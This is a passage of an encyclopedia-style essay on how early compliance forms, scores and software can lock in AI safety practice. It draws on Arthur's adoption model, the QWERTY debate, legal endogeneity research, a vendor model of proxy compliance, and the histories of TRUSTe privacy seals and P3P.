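# Path dependence from early compliance tooling in AI safety practice

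## Path dependence, lock-in and compliance tools

Path dependence from early compliance tooling is the possibility that the first forms, tests and software made for a new rule keep shaping how organisations practise AI safety after better methods have appeared. Regulators use "AI safety" broadly to mean finding and reducing the harm that AI systems do, from biased hiring decisions to the misuse of very capable models. Laws usually state duties about such harm in general terms, so somebody has to turn those duties into tests that engineers can run or forms that managers can sign.

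Suppose a regulator asks every employer that uses hiring software to report one number for how differently the software treats men and women. (The US four-fifths rule of 1978, which compares the rates at which employers select different groups, is a real rule roughly like this.) Vendors write programs to compute the number, consultants learn to explain it, and employers put it into their contracts with suppliers. Five years later, researchers publish a measure that catches unfair treatment the old number misses. Employers might switch within a year or two, or report both. They might also keep reporting only the old number, because the programs, the contracts and the regulator's form all depend on it, while only researchers use the new measure.

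Economists use *path dependence* to mean that an outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. Puffert's research survey, *Path Dependence*, illustrates this with railway track. The engineer George Stephenson copied the track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had learned his trade. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have mostly favoured something broader. *Lock-in* occurs when users keep an option because leaving it costs too much, even when a better one exists. *Crowding out* is a looser effect in which work on one method reduces the money, attention or legal credit available to another. An employer could be free to adopt the new bias measure and still never do it because the old one uses up the whole audit budget.

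*Compliance tooling* covers the templates, checklists, tests and software that organisations use to show that they follow a rule. A *template* is a fixed form, official or private, that sets out what evidence of compliance must contain. These tools may be no easier to replace than railway track. The economic historian Paul David (1994) argued in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that the information channels and codes an organisation needs to function resemble highly durable capital assets. A reporting form is a code in this sense, because staff learn it, records accumulate in it, and departments that never meet rely on each other to complete it in the same way.

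### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard model of how an early lead becomes permanent comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everybody joins it, and nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

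The model itself has two technologies, A and B, and a long line of users who arrive one at a time. Half of the users have a natural preference for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. Each makes one choice and keeps it. A user's payoff from an option is what the option is worth to that kind of user, plus an amount *r* for every earlier adopter. The extra amount stands for all the ways in which earlier users make an option better for later ones, such as the experience that goes into improved versions. A user who prefers B by an amount *g* will therefore choose A as soon as

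*r* × (number of A users − number of B users) > *g*.

As an invented example, let A and B be two programs for testing hiring software. Half of all employers value A at 12 and B at 9, and the other half value A at 9 and B at 12, so *g* is 3. Let *r* be 0.4. When A is seven users ahead, its lead is worth 2.8, and an employer who prefers B still buys B. When A is eight ahead, its lead is worth 3.2, so the same employer buys A, as does every employer after that. Until one program gets eight ahead, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. From a level start, each program has an even chance of winning, and the contest takes 64 arrivals on average to settle. But if the first four employers all prefer A, its chance of taking the whole market rises to three in four.

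Arthur concluded that when each adopter adds value for the next, the market outcome may be inefficient even though every user chooses rationally, and small taxes or subsidies may fail to change it. He also concluded that the outcome can't be predicted from users' preferences alone, and that small early events, which average out in other markets, can decide it. If *r* is zero or negative, the market shares in the model drift towards half and half whatever order adopters arrive in.

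His point about subsidies matters for regulators who hope to correct a poor start later, because delay makes the correction more expensive. In the invented market, once A is twenty users ahead, a subsidy for B has to exceed 5 to win back even the employers who like B best. Once A is fifty users ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 17.

Neither program in that market is better for everyone, so the example does not yet show a good method losing to a bad one. Suppose a third program, C, appears when A has forty users and B has none, and C is worth 20 to any employer before anyone else uses it. The next employer would buy A, because it would get at least 25 from A (9 plus forty times 0.4) and only 20 from C. Suppose also that old users benefit from new ones, as they would with a shared reporting format. If all forty-one employers then used C, each would get 36, compared with 25 or 28 from A. If switching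 costs each employer 5, they all gain by switching together, but any employer who switches alone loses. If it costs each of them 15, they should stay with A, even though C is the better program.

Arthur reached his result with a simplified model in which users cannot wait or look ahead, and nobody owns the technologies or cuts prices to attract early customers. His critics' objections started with these simplifications.

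### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, whose history David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years from 1867 rearranging the keys of his machine so that the typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon developed machines without typebars. A rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, placed in its home row ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

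David traced this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. He named three features of the resulting system. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the layout a typist had memorized and the machine an office owned were useful only if they matched. The second was economies of scale, since every QWERTY machine an office bought made QWERTY training more valuable, and every trained typist made buying the machine more worthwhile. The third, which he called quasi-irreversibility of investment, was that typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost, so they fitted their machines to the typists.

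Something similar could plausibly happen in compliance work. A vendor can add a new bias measure to its program fairly quickly, but auditors trained on the old measure, contracts that name it and years of past results are much slower to change. The vendor, like the typewriter makers, will therefore sell what fits the existing training, contracts and records.

David also made the stronger claim that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence came from a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments of the 1940s, an employer who retrained typists on the Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost within ten days of their return to work.

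In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in the magazine Reason. They had found a copy of the Navy study after a long search. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised their measured starting speed and lowered their measured final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting tests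 was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cited a later investigator, Earle Strong, who reported that Dvorak, the patent's owner, had conducted the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the agency that buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the retraining would never pay for itself.

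Other measurements are consistent with a modest Dvorak advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0 percent better. Puffert cites an estimate of about 10 percent by the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman. Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's mechanism, the typing lessons that outside teachers gave on QWERTY machines. He seems right that the keyboard's history may well have depended on the order of events, which makes QWERTY a plausible case of path dependence. But he also seems right that the claim that switching would cost more than it gains still stands, so QWERTY is a weak example of harm from path dependence.

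The Navy study is a practical warning for anyone judging AI safety methods. A new method may be tested by the people who made it, and others may keep quoting their numbers after a contrary result. David repeated the Navy's ten-day figure in 1985, about three decades after Strong's test had contradicted it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on the subject were treating three different claims as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts and does no harm. Their example is a man who parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to start that way. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time, or correcting it would cost more than it is worth. In third-degree path dependence, someone knew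 that a better arrangement was feasible, but people still did not adopt it. They argued that only this third kind is a failure. In the invented market, employers who stay with A make no mistake when moving costs 15, but they do make one when moving costs 5 if they know about C and could organise a joint move cheaply.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought such failures were rare, because an avoidable loss is also a business opportunity. The owner of a better product can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money from later ones. They gave the example of home video recorders. Sony's Betamax format went on sale in 1975 and had nearly the whole American market for almost two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with longer recording times, and by the middle of 1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Laboratory evidence also supports their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle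 of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants who stayed with an inferior product over time and found none.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answered that the third category makes little sense. If everyone knew that they would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would soon make it. He and Arthur had used "lock-in" to mean a stable position that nobody can improve by moving alone, and that ends only when something outside changes the terms. Such a position can be good or bad. David added that the cost of escape, which his critics counted as a reason to call the present state efficient, may result from an early decision that somebody could have made differently. This point is more useful to a regulator drafting its first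 template, because a second-degree case is a good reason to take care before issuing a form, though not a reason to replace an existing one now.

*Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in to inferior outcomes, but added that outside markets "less is known". That caveat may apply to compliance tooling, because its buyers want a measurement that the regulator, a court or a customer will accept. The inventor of a better bias measure can give the program away and may still be unable to supply that acceptance. A regulator, unlike a typewriter maker, can make everyone switch at once by changing the form.

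Britain's coal wagons are a case in which regulation raised the cost of change. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in very small wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who calculated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent a year. The railways kept the small wagons because earlier regulations, meant to protect wagon owners, required them either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have come only after most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced soon after the government nationalised coal and the railways. Puffert hesitates to call this a third-degree case, since nobody has worked out what changing the rules earlier would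 have cost, but it is still a closer parallel to compliance tooling than the keyboard is.

Writers on AI governance have begun to apply the idea. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, lists path dependence among the properties of AI systems in society and concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. He argues from the general behaviour of complex systems, so the claim still needs to be tested on particular rules.

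### Four questions for a particular case

Old tools are easy to find, and their age proves little. A somewhat inferior measure that everybody shares can be better than five good ones whose results can't be compared. When every employer reports the same number, a regulator can compare employers with one another and this year with last year, and changing the measure spoils both comparisons. The *r* in Arthur's model represents a real benefit to users. Railways also benefit from a shared standard, on a larger scale. Puffert judges that the narrowness of Stephenson's track has cost far less than the variety of widths that developed alongside it. North America had six widths in common use by the 1870s, and Spain still keeps its own because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

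The term "path dependence" can also be applied too broadly, and *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* criticizes social scientists for doing so. Four questions test whether the term applies.

1. Was there a real early choice? Path dependence requires that things could have gone another way, so there must have been a live alternative when the regulator or the first vendors settled on a method. If every sensible person would have chosen the same method at the time, its success needs no further explanation. QWERTY did have rivals on sale in the 1880s and 1890s.

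2. What reinforces it? Somebody has to be able to point to the thing that makes the next user more likely to follow the last one: trained staff, compatible software, a contract clause, a regulator's acceptance. Mere habit, or a lack of interest in the subject, would also keep an old form in use, but a new form could then displace it with little effort.

3. Is a later method better on evidence? The comparison has to concern the harm that the rule is meant to reduce, and it should come from someone other than the method's inventor. Newness is no evidence, and neither is greater technical refinement. On this question the strong version of the QWERTY story broke down.

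4. Did the old method persist after its reason had gone, or after switching had become worthwhile? QWERTY outlived the jamming typebars that produced it, which is a sign of path dependence, but the retraining tests suggest that a switch never became worth its cost. Scott's figures for the coal wagons suggest that there it did, at least for society as a whole. To answer for a compliance tool one needs dates and costs: when the better method became known, what a change would have required of the organisations using the old one, and how long they and the regulator then waited.

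## How a legal duty becomes a form, a score and a product

Arthur's model starts with two finished products competing for users, but a new legal duty comes with no product, so somebody has to make one. A law might require employers to "manage bias" in their hiring software, with no further detail. Within a few years, an employer might meet that duty by buying a program that produces a single number, and a court might treat the number as evidence of fairness. Lawyers, programmers, auditors, buyers and judges all help turn the duty into that number. They mostly act for sensible reasons, but each group tends to narrow the duty a little and make the result harder to change.

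### Lawyers and templates

The employer's lawyers and personnel managers are usually the first to interpret the duty. "Bias" could cover who sees the job advertisement, whether the screening test measures anything the job needs, how the software treats a disabled applicant, and how much selection rates differ between men and women. Lawyers have to keep the employer from losing lawsuits, so they tend to concentrate on what a claimant could prove most easily, probably the difference in selection rates. The law still covers the other harms, but nobody at the company is working on them.

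The legal scholar Ari Waldman found this narrowing in privacy law through interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and software vendors (*Privacy Law's False Promise*, 2020). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with risks to the people whose data a company holds, and the lawyers he interviewed knew this. But one of them, a company's deputy general counsel, told him that many of the risk programmes the lawyer had seen dealt more with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Waldman concedes that this focus can be useful, since a possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue gets executives to take privacy seriously.

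An interpretation is easy to reverse while it is only a memo, but harder once it spreads. Waldman watched privacy professionals swap experiences and recommendations at industry conferences, which helps explain why many companies have similar checklists. A lawyer who prefers a different reading then has to defend it alone. Regulators may not step in for years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in practice the main federal privacy regulator in the United States, averaged only about ten privacy cases a year, and Waldman argues that companies can use the delay to entrench their own readings before any court has ruled.

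The next product is a template. The employer's form might have boxes for the name of the program, the groups it compared, the difference in their selection rates, the date and a manager's signature. This gives a small employer with no lawyer something definite to do about bias. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI through voluntary industry standards, but accepts a trade-off in which detailed specifications give people clear guidance and are more likely to become obsolete.

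A form like this mostly leaves out the analyst's reasoning. It has a box for the difference in selection rates but no place to record the analyst's worry that only thirty people applied, or that the screening test has little to do with the job. People later in the process see only that the form is complete. A former Google employee told Waldman about a manager who explained that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

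Every completed form also makes the next one more useful, because the employer can compare this year with last year. After five years of selection rates, it can show a trend. A new measure would start with no history, and the employer can't calculate it for earlier years if it never collected the necessary data.

### Programmers and vendors

A manager can write a doubt in the margin of a paper form, but in a program, a box on that form becomes a field that accepts a number, compares it with a threshold and turns green or red. The programmer has to choose the threshold, decide whether "selected" means an interview or a job offer, and decide how to handle applicants who did not state their sex. These decisions are partly legal, although they may look like technical details.

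Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, made this argument about financial firms in *Technologies of Compliance*, which Caroline Bradley reviewed for the online law journal Jotwell in 2009. Regulators had chosen to give firms broad principles for managing risk. The programmers who built the firms' compliance systems turned these principles into rules a computer could apply. Managers did not necessarily understand the change, and regulators could not see who had made it or why. Bamberger concluded that software meant to control risk had become a source of risk. He wanted more transparency, regulators with more technical expertise, and more room for human judgment.

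Privacy software later became a large market of this kind. Waldman reported in the blog ProMarket that a trade association had profiled 51 privacy-software vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. Almost 72 percent of vendors at some point claimed that their products achieved general GDPR compliance, but most products covered at best two or three of the law's many requirements. Some vendors concentrated on the parts of the law that they could put into code. One firm that promised easy compliance with "any data-related legislation" had 13 employees, none of them lawyers. These figures don't show that customers neglected the requirements that the software left out, but a company that believes it has bought full compliance has little reason to spend more on them.

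Some of the parts of a legal duty that forms and scores leave out may be impossible to code. Frank Pasquale argues in the George Washington Law Review that accountability depends on a responsible person giving reasons in ordinary language. He names corporate compliance as one of the areas where this limits automation.

Software also makes a measure more expensive to replace. The bias field takes data from the applicant database and passes its result to a dashboard, an annual report and perhaps a contract-management system. If the employer replaces the single number with a pair of error rates, somebody has to change all of these. AI may make such work much cheaper. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) discusses AI as a reason compliance costs may vanish. Cheap programming would remove much of the integration cost, and perhaps some of the retraining, but the employer would still be missing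 years of data and would still have to persuade a regulator to accept the new measure.

### Auditors and buyers

An auditor needs questions that two competent people would answer the same way. For the hiring program, the auditor might ask whether the employer filled in the field, whether the arithmetic is right and whether a manager signed. The auditor can answer all three without learning whether the hiring is fair.

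Something similar happened with the assessments the FTC demands in privacy settlements. Its 2011 order against Google required a qualified, independent third party to assess the company's privacy programme roughly every two years. Waldman read the public version of the first assessment, from 2012, and found that it closely followed the wording of the order and cited Google's own answers and statements as evidence. He explains that in a true audit the auditor examines evidence independently, whereas this kind of assessment relies on management's assertions and usually on goals set by management. The public version is redacted, so the assessor may have seen more than it shows, but outsiders could not use it to tell whether the programme worked.

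Auditors who have trained on a checklist have their own reasons to keep it. It lets them compare clients, and if something goes wrong, they can defend having followed the usual list more easily than having tried a better one.

Buyers then ask for the audit report in their procurement questionnaires. A large company might ask all its suppliers whether they test for bias and tell them to attach the latest report. The buyer may record only a yes or a no, leaving out even the score. If ninety-five of a supplier's hundred customers want the old report, the supplier has to keep producing it even if it prefers the newer method. Each additional buyer who copies the questionnaire makes the old report slightly more valuable. This is a concrete source of *r* in Arthur's model, the amount each earlier adopter adds to an option's value.

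Mueller and Yoo expect voluntary standards to compete, letting organisations learn which practices work best and choose them. This seems most likely early on, before the questionnaires become alike. Even afterwards, a supplier is less locked in than a QWERTY typist was, because it can produce both the old report and the new one. Whether it does will depend largely on what the second report costs and whether anyone gives the supplier credit for it.

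### Courts and legal endogeneity

Regulators and courts can give the most valuable credit, which is legal safety. Legislators sometimes grant it in advance through a *safe harbour*, a specified practice that the law accepts as compliance or as strong evidence of it. The EU's "presumption of conformity" for products that follow certain standards works similarly. Courts can also reach much the same result gradually, without legislators planning it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term *legal endogeneity* for this process, in which courts and regulators come to adopt the regulated organisations' own idea of compliance.

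Edelman studied American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without precisely defining it or specifying how employers should prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures, diversity offices and formal evaluations, none of which the statutes explicitly required. Employers' lawyers then pointed to these structures in court. In Waldman's summary of Edelman's account, judges at first only mentioned the structures, later treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually sometimes accepted their existence as enough to show that an employer had not discriminated.

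Grievance procedures that employers had developed for themselves became part of the legal test in sexual harassment cases. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that merely having a procedure did not protect an employer from a claim, but suggested that a better one might have helped. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Court turned this suggestion into a defence, which required the employer to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided.

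*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how common such reasoning was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The team found 34,578 opinions from district courts, where cases begin, and 16,604 from appeals courts in a legal database. They put the opinions in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how the judges had treated 45 types of organisational structure.

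The researchers counted a judge as *deferring* only if the judge treated a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), for instance, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

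Deference became more common over the period. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In appeals court opinions, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they found it in almost 30 percent. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. A judge deciding whether an AI system was "safe" would often face the same difficulty.

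Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study who won. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, after controlling for claim type, court, year and other factors. The reduction was nearly as large as for a structure the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to about as many structures as they examined. When they examined a structure and found it inadequate, employees were much more likely to win.

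The opinions don't show whether deference caused these outcomes, because a judge may decide for the employer first and mention the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that this fully explains the pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who are otherwise more favourable to employees. It also held when employers sought to win without a trial, although judges in such cases are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. The same-judge comparison is probably the most persuasive evidence, but the cases may still have differed in ways the coders did not record.

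This history also comes fairly close to showing a better method losing out. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that employers increased the number of women and minority managers when they had definite goals and had to answer for meeting them, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. A judge who defers to employers gives the same legal credit for either kind of programme, and the weaker kind may well be less trouble. The research does not show how many employers would have changed programmes if judges had examined them more closely.

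### Open-ended law and privacy officers

Edelman's account begins with vague law, which leaves employers free to decide what compliance means. Bamberger's later work with Deirdre Mulligan suggests that this freedom can also do good. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) presented the first study in fifteen years of how American corporations managed privacy. For it, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics that US privacy law was weak, incomplete and confusing as written, but argued that the critics had ignored what companies actually did.

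Their book *Privacy on the Ground* followed in 2015. Waldman (2017) summarises it in *Designing Without Privacy* as reporting that privacy officers with real power were pushing their companies to take consumers' privacy seriously and build it into new technology. Open-ended law could strengthen these officers. Almost anyone can do the job if the duty can be met by completing a fixed form, but a company that has to work out what the duty means for each new product needs somebody senior whose judgment other managers respect.

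Waldman accepts that such officers exist but argues that they can't do the work alone. In his interviews, many engineers made privacy decisions case by case, put speed and efficiency first, and had a narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. He also notes that Bamberger and Mulligan's account of corporate practice drew on nine leading professionals at multinational companies. Their accounts are good evidence of what is possible under vague law but weaker evidence of what is usual. Waldman's interviews were limited too, and neither set of interviews can establish whether consumers ended up with more privacy.

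The outcome probably depends less on how vague a legal duty is than on whether someone has both the authority and the incentive to check that the harm has gone down. Waldman himself observes that precise rules about procedure can also produce paper trails with little substance.

### Why a vendor stops at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model what an AI vendor would rationally do when such checking is weak. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system and a deployer uses it. The vendor chooses its *auditability*, *t*, which is how easily others can check the system, and its *mitigation*, *e*, which is how much it actually reduces the probability of harm. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the probability if the vendor does nothing.

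The deployer buys the system if *t* reaches a fixed minimum, the *procurement floor*, written here as *t*₀. It then chooses how much to monitor the system, *m*. In the units of their worked example, where most of the model's constants equal 1, the chance that somebody obtains usable evidence is

1 − exp(−*t* − *m*).

The vendor can expect a penalty when harm occurs and there is evidence of it. Independent auditors add an amount, Δ, to the vendor's exposure, and the vendor can't reduce Δ by being less open.

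Evidence also helps the deployer to recover some of its losses, but only if it can credibly threaten to leave or to claim compensation. Burnat and Davidson therefore divide the share it can recover by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the cost of switching to another vendor. The deployer monitors up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gained:

*m* = (θ − *e*) / (1 + *s*) × exp(−*t*₀ − *m*).

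If switching becomes more expensive, the right-hand side shrinks and the deployer monitors less.

The vendor must reach the floor to make a sale. Going higher would cost money, win no extra sales and make penalties more likely. The deployer would respond by monitoring somewhat less, but not enough to offset the extra evidence. The vendor therefore stops exactly at *t*₀.

Mitigation costs money as well, but it makes harm less likely, and so also penalties. The vendor mitigates until the cost of a little more equals the penalties it would avoid:

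*e* = 1 − exp(−*t*₀ − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ,

or *e* = θ if that is smaller, because nobody can remove more harm than there is. The 1 + *m* appears because the deployer relaxes its monitoring when the vendor mitigates more, which gives the vendor a small extra reason to do so.

*Proxy compliance* means meeting the visible requirement while mitigating less of the harm than would be best for society. In the worked example, θ is 0.6 and the floor is 0.2. The harm is large enough, relative to the burden of mitigating it, that removing all of it would be best for society, so the best level of mitigation is 0.6.

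| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching cost ("portability") | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching cost and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Portability helps, but in the last row the audit alone would have been enough. Burnat and Davidson calculate that a Δ of about 0.42 achieves full mitigation at any switching cost. Monitoring then falls to zero because no harm is left to find. Their equation also implies that a regulator could get the same result by raising the floor from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale that ends at 1. They add that an audit can itself turn into proxy compliance, since a captured or purely ceremonial auditor contributes little to Δ. An assessment that rests on the company's own statements, as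 Google's seems to have done, would probably contribute little too.

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to any real market. The model has one vendor and one period, so the vendor has no rivals and no reputation to protect. It takes the floor and the switching cost as given. Perhaps most importantly, buyers in the model look only at whether the vendor meets the floor. If enough of them would pay more for a safer system, the vendor would have a reason to mitigate, which the equations leave out.

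The model also concerns lock-in to an AI vendor rather than to a method of measuring safety. An employer can change either its vendor or its bias measure without changing the other. Reducing one kind of lock-in may even increase the other, because common formats make vendors easier to replace but give everybody a reason to keep the format. The model has only one equilibrium, so the order of past events doesn't affect the outcome. If a regulator introduced a strong independent audit, the vendor's best choice would change at once, whatever tests people had used before. Weak compliance can therefore persist without path dependence.

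The vendor's reason for stopping at the minimum carries over. Suppose that buyers' questionnaires name the old bias measure, and a researcher offers the vendor a test that costs nothing to adopt and finds more unfair treatment. The vendor may well decline, because running the test would win no sales and would produce evidence that a regulator or a claimant could use. An old measure may therefore survive because vendors would rather not know what a better one would find. In that case, making it cheaper to switch would not help much.

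## Privacy seals and consent banners

Since the late 1990s, website operators have been buying tools to show that they respect privacy. Enough time has passed to see which tools lasted and why. Most of these tools follow a model called *notice and consent*, in which a company describes what it does with people's data, and people either agree or go elsewhere. A company can easily prove that it published a description and that somebody clicked a button, but it is much harder to prove that the person understood the choice or that the company kept its word.

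### TRUSTe's seals

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a nonprofit that let websites display a privacy seal if they met its rules. At first, a site only had to have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. The companies behind TRUSTe hoped private certification would make FTC regulation unnecessary, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to a comprehensive privacy law.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman (2009) tested whether trustworthy sites get the seals more often than untrustworthy ones. If they don't, a seal should not raise a visitor's confidence. Edelman checked about half a million of the most visited websites for seals and compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed.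 It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have a TRUSTe seal. Economists call this *adverse selection*. When a certifier relies mostly on what applicants say about themselves, the sites with the most to hide gain the most from applying. The problem seems to have grown with the programme. SiteAdvisor later found nothing wrong with any of the 28 sites that had seals in January 1998, but it rated 3.4 percent of the 1,554 sites that had them in January 2006 as untrustworthy.

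Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor penalised spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's test without breaking any TRUSTe rule. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was weaker but still statistically significant. His results are good evidence that visitors were wrong to treat the seal as a general sign of honesty, and weaker evidence that certified sites broke their privacy promises.

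TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But the FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and its chief executive described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

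BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. It issued only 631 privacy certificates, built up a backlog and eventually stopped taking applications. The stricter program lost to the laxer one, but which of them started first probably had little to do with it. Websites paid the certifier, visitors could not tell a strict seal from a lax one, and the lax seal was easier to get.

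### P3P and its invalid codes

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the format in 2002. A website translated its policy into a code, and the visitor's browser compared the code with the visitor's settings. A short version, the *compact policy*, used tokens of three or four letters to describe a site's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. For example, TEL meant telemarketing.

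Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to adopt P3P. By default, its Internet Explorer browser blocked cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, unless the cookies came with a P3P compact policy. But the browser only checked the policy for combinations of tokens that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored tokens it did not recognise and never checked whether the required ones were there.

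People noticed this weakness almost at once. In January 2002 Lorrie Cranor (2002), one of P3P's designers, objected on a public mailing list to a proposed code that would pass the filter and then add a token meaning, in her paraphrase, "just kidding". *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Amazon's entire code was "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had been "HONK". About 98 percent of the faulty codes still got their cookies past the browser.

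Many administrators had copied a code that worked. Almost a quarter of the faulty policies consisted of the same three tokens, which Microsoft's support site recommended as a fix for a cookie problem. A technical blog had recommended another code, which contained no formal errors and appeared on 4,360 sites. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of those sites by hand. They found no privacy policy on half of them, and none of the policies on the other half matched the code. Certification didn't help much either, since 134 of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies had errors.

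P3P did not lock in, despite an early start, an official standard and support from the leading browser. Microsoft eventually dropped it, and the W3C declared it obsolete in 2018. Copying had made particular codes popular, but hardly anyone depended on what they meant, so little was lost when they disappeared. Leon and colleagues thought that sites would have corrected their codes if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty ones, but expected some to switch to errors that software could not detect.

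### Consent platforms and the consent string

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and set stricter conditions for valid consent. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, already required websites to get consent before storing cookies they did not strictly need. Software companies responded with the *consent management platform*, a service that displays a banner, records the visitor's choice and passes it on to other companies.

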